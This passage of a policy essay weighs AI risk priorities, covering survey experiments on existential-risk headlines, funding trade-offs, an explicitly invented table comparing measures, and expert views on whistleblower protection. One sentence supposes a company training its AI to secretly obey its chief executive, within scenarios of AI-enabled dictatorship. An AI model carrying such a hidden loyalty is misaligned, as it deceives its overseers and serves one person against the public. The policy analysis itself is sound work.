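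Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect public opinion. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans but including 1,500 from Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risks from AI, others read five about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. They then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much those outcomes would matter.

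The headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers of these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. Participants in that experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

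This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But participants could call every danger serious, whereas legislatures with limited time and foundations with limited money have to choose among them. The experiments also measured opinions after a single reading, and years of news coverage may have a different effect. A foundation could also move all its grants from algorithmic bias to extinction risk without any change in public opinion.

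To find out whether the warnings about extinction have shifted budgets and laws, researchers would have to track grants, bills and regulators' working hours over several years, and make a reasonable estimate of what would have happened without the warnings. Price accepts that money and time are limited, but he sees this as a reason for the same people to work on near and distant risks together, since governments have to regulate AI for both.

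A ranking is also meant to move money from one problem to another. A funder who moves money from work on algorithmic bias to a programme that would prevent more harm has not been distracted. The critics' complaint is much stronger against a funder who moved the money because a story was frightening, without comparing how much harm each programme would prevent.

### Measures that help in several scenarios

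A funder who cannot rank the scenarios can look for measures that would help in most of them. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends Robust Decision Making, in which planners ask which actions would work across many possible futures and which trade-offs they are willing to make. According to the paper, planning for a single expected future leads to gridlock if people cannot agree on the assumptions and to overconfidence if events turn out differently.

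One simple version is to ask how far each measure falls short of the best one in each scenario. The figures in this table, which are invented, show what percentage of the risk in each scenario a measure would remove for the same money.

| Measure | Lasting dictatorship | Great-power war | Class conflict | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide control of military AI | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Emergency contacts between rival governments | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
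| Shares in AI companies for everyone | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Whistleblower protection is not the best measure in any of the three scenarios, but it is close to the best in each, and it has the highest average if the scenarios matter equally. But if dictatorship accounts for more than 40% of the total expected loss, and war and class conflict share the rest equally, dividing control of military AI prevents more harm. A measure that helps in every scenario is therefore most attractive to people who have no idea which scenario matters most, and a rough ranking may be enough to justify a more specialised measure.

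Whistleblower protection has some support outside this invented table. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts to judge 27 measures against four dangers: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. For each danger, between 66% and 75% agreed that protecting whistleblowers would reduce it. Agreement was even higher for reporting safety incidents, at 70% to 91%.

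In the dictatorship scenario, an engineer could reveal that a company was training its AI to secretly obey the chief executive. In the war scenario, an officer could warn legislators that the army was about to drop human approval for counterstrikes. The benefit is less obvious in the class conflict scenario, because most of what happens is public and legal.

Uuk and colleagues asked experts for their views on the measures but did not test whether the measures work. They also told the experts to assume that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well, and that competent regulators would supervise it. The last assumption fails if a president has put loyal officials in charge of the regulators. Whistleblowing also depends on employees who can see what is happening. If AI replaces most of a laboratory's researchers, few people will be left to report a secret loyalty,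 so the protection is weakest late in the scenario, when the danger is greatest.

Some measures help in one scenario and do harm in another. A single government agency that controlled the most advanced AI could keep it away from terrorists, but the dictatorship scenario begins with such an agency. Jecker and colleagues argue that the worst policies increase several existential risks at once. Planners should therefore check how a measure would work in every scenario on their list, including those it wasn't designed for. They might then decide to give the legislature and the courts equally good AI before the agency opens.
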